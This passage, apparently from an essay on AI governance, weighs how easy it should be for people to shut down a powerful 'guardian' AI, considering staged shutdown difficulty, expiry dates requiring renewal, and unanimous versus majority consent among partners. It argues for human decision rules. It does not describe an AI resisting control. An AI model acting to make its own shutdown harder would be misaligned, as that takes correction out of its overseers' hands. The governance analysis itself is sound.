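The harm from a shutdown depends on how quickly rivals could use it. In the earlier example of hidden chips, three years of better methods could cut a secret training run from years to hours. A month without the guardian would therefore matter little at first, but later a weekend could be long enough for a rival to finish a run. This suggests making the guardian easy to switch off in its first months, when its faults are least known, and harder to switch off afterwards. The builder would still face an irreversible decision eventually,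 but with better evidence than it had at launch.

With an expiry date, the guardian stops unless people renew it. Someone who doubts it then only has to withhold consent, which is easier than organising a shutdown. But rivals who know the date can prepare a project to run the day after. Renewal can also become a habit, as it did with the British income tax. Bostrom sees the same danger in AI pauses, which governments might keep extending without ever declaring them permanent.

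The renewal rule determines who can end the guardian. If every partner must agree, any one of them can end the guardian by refusing, just as it could by withholding an encryption key. If renewal needs only a majority, the others can overrule a partner that refuses for selfish reasons, but they can also overrule the only partner that has noticed a fault.
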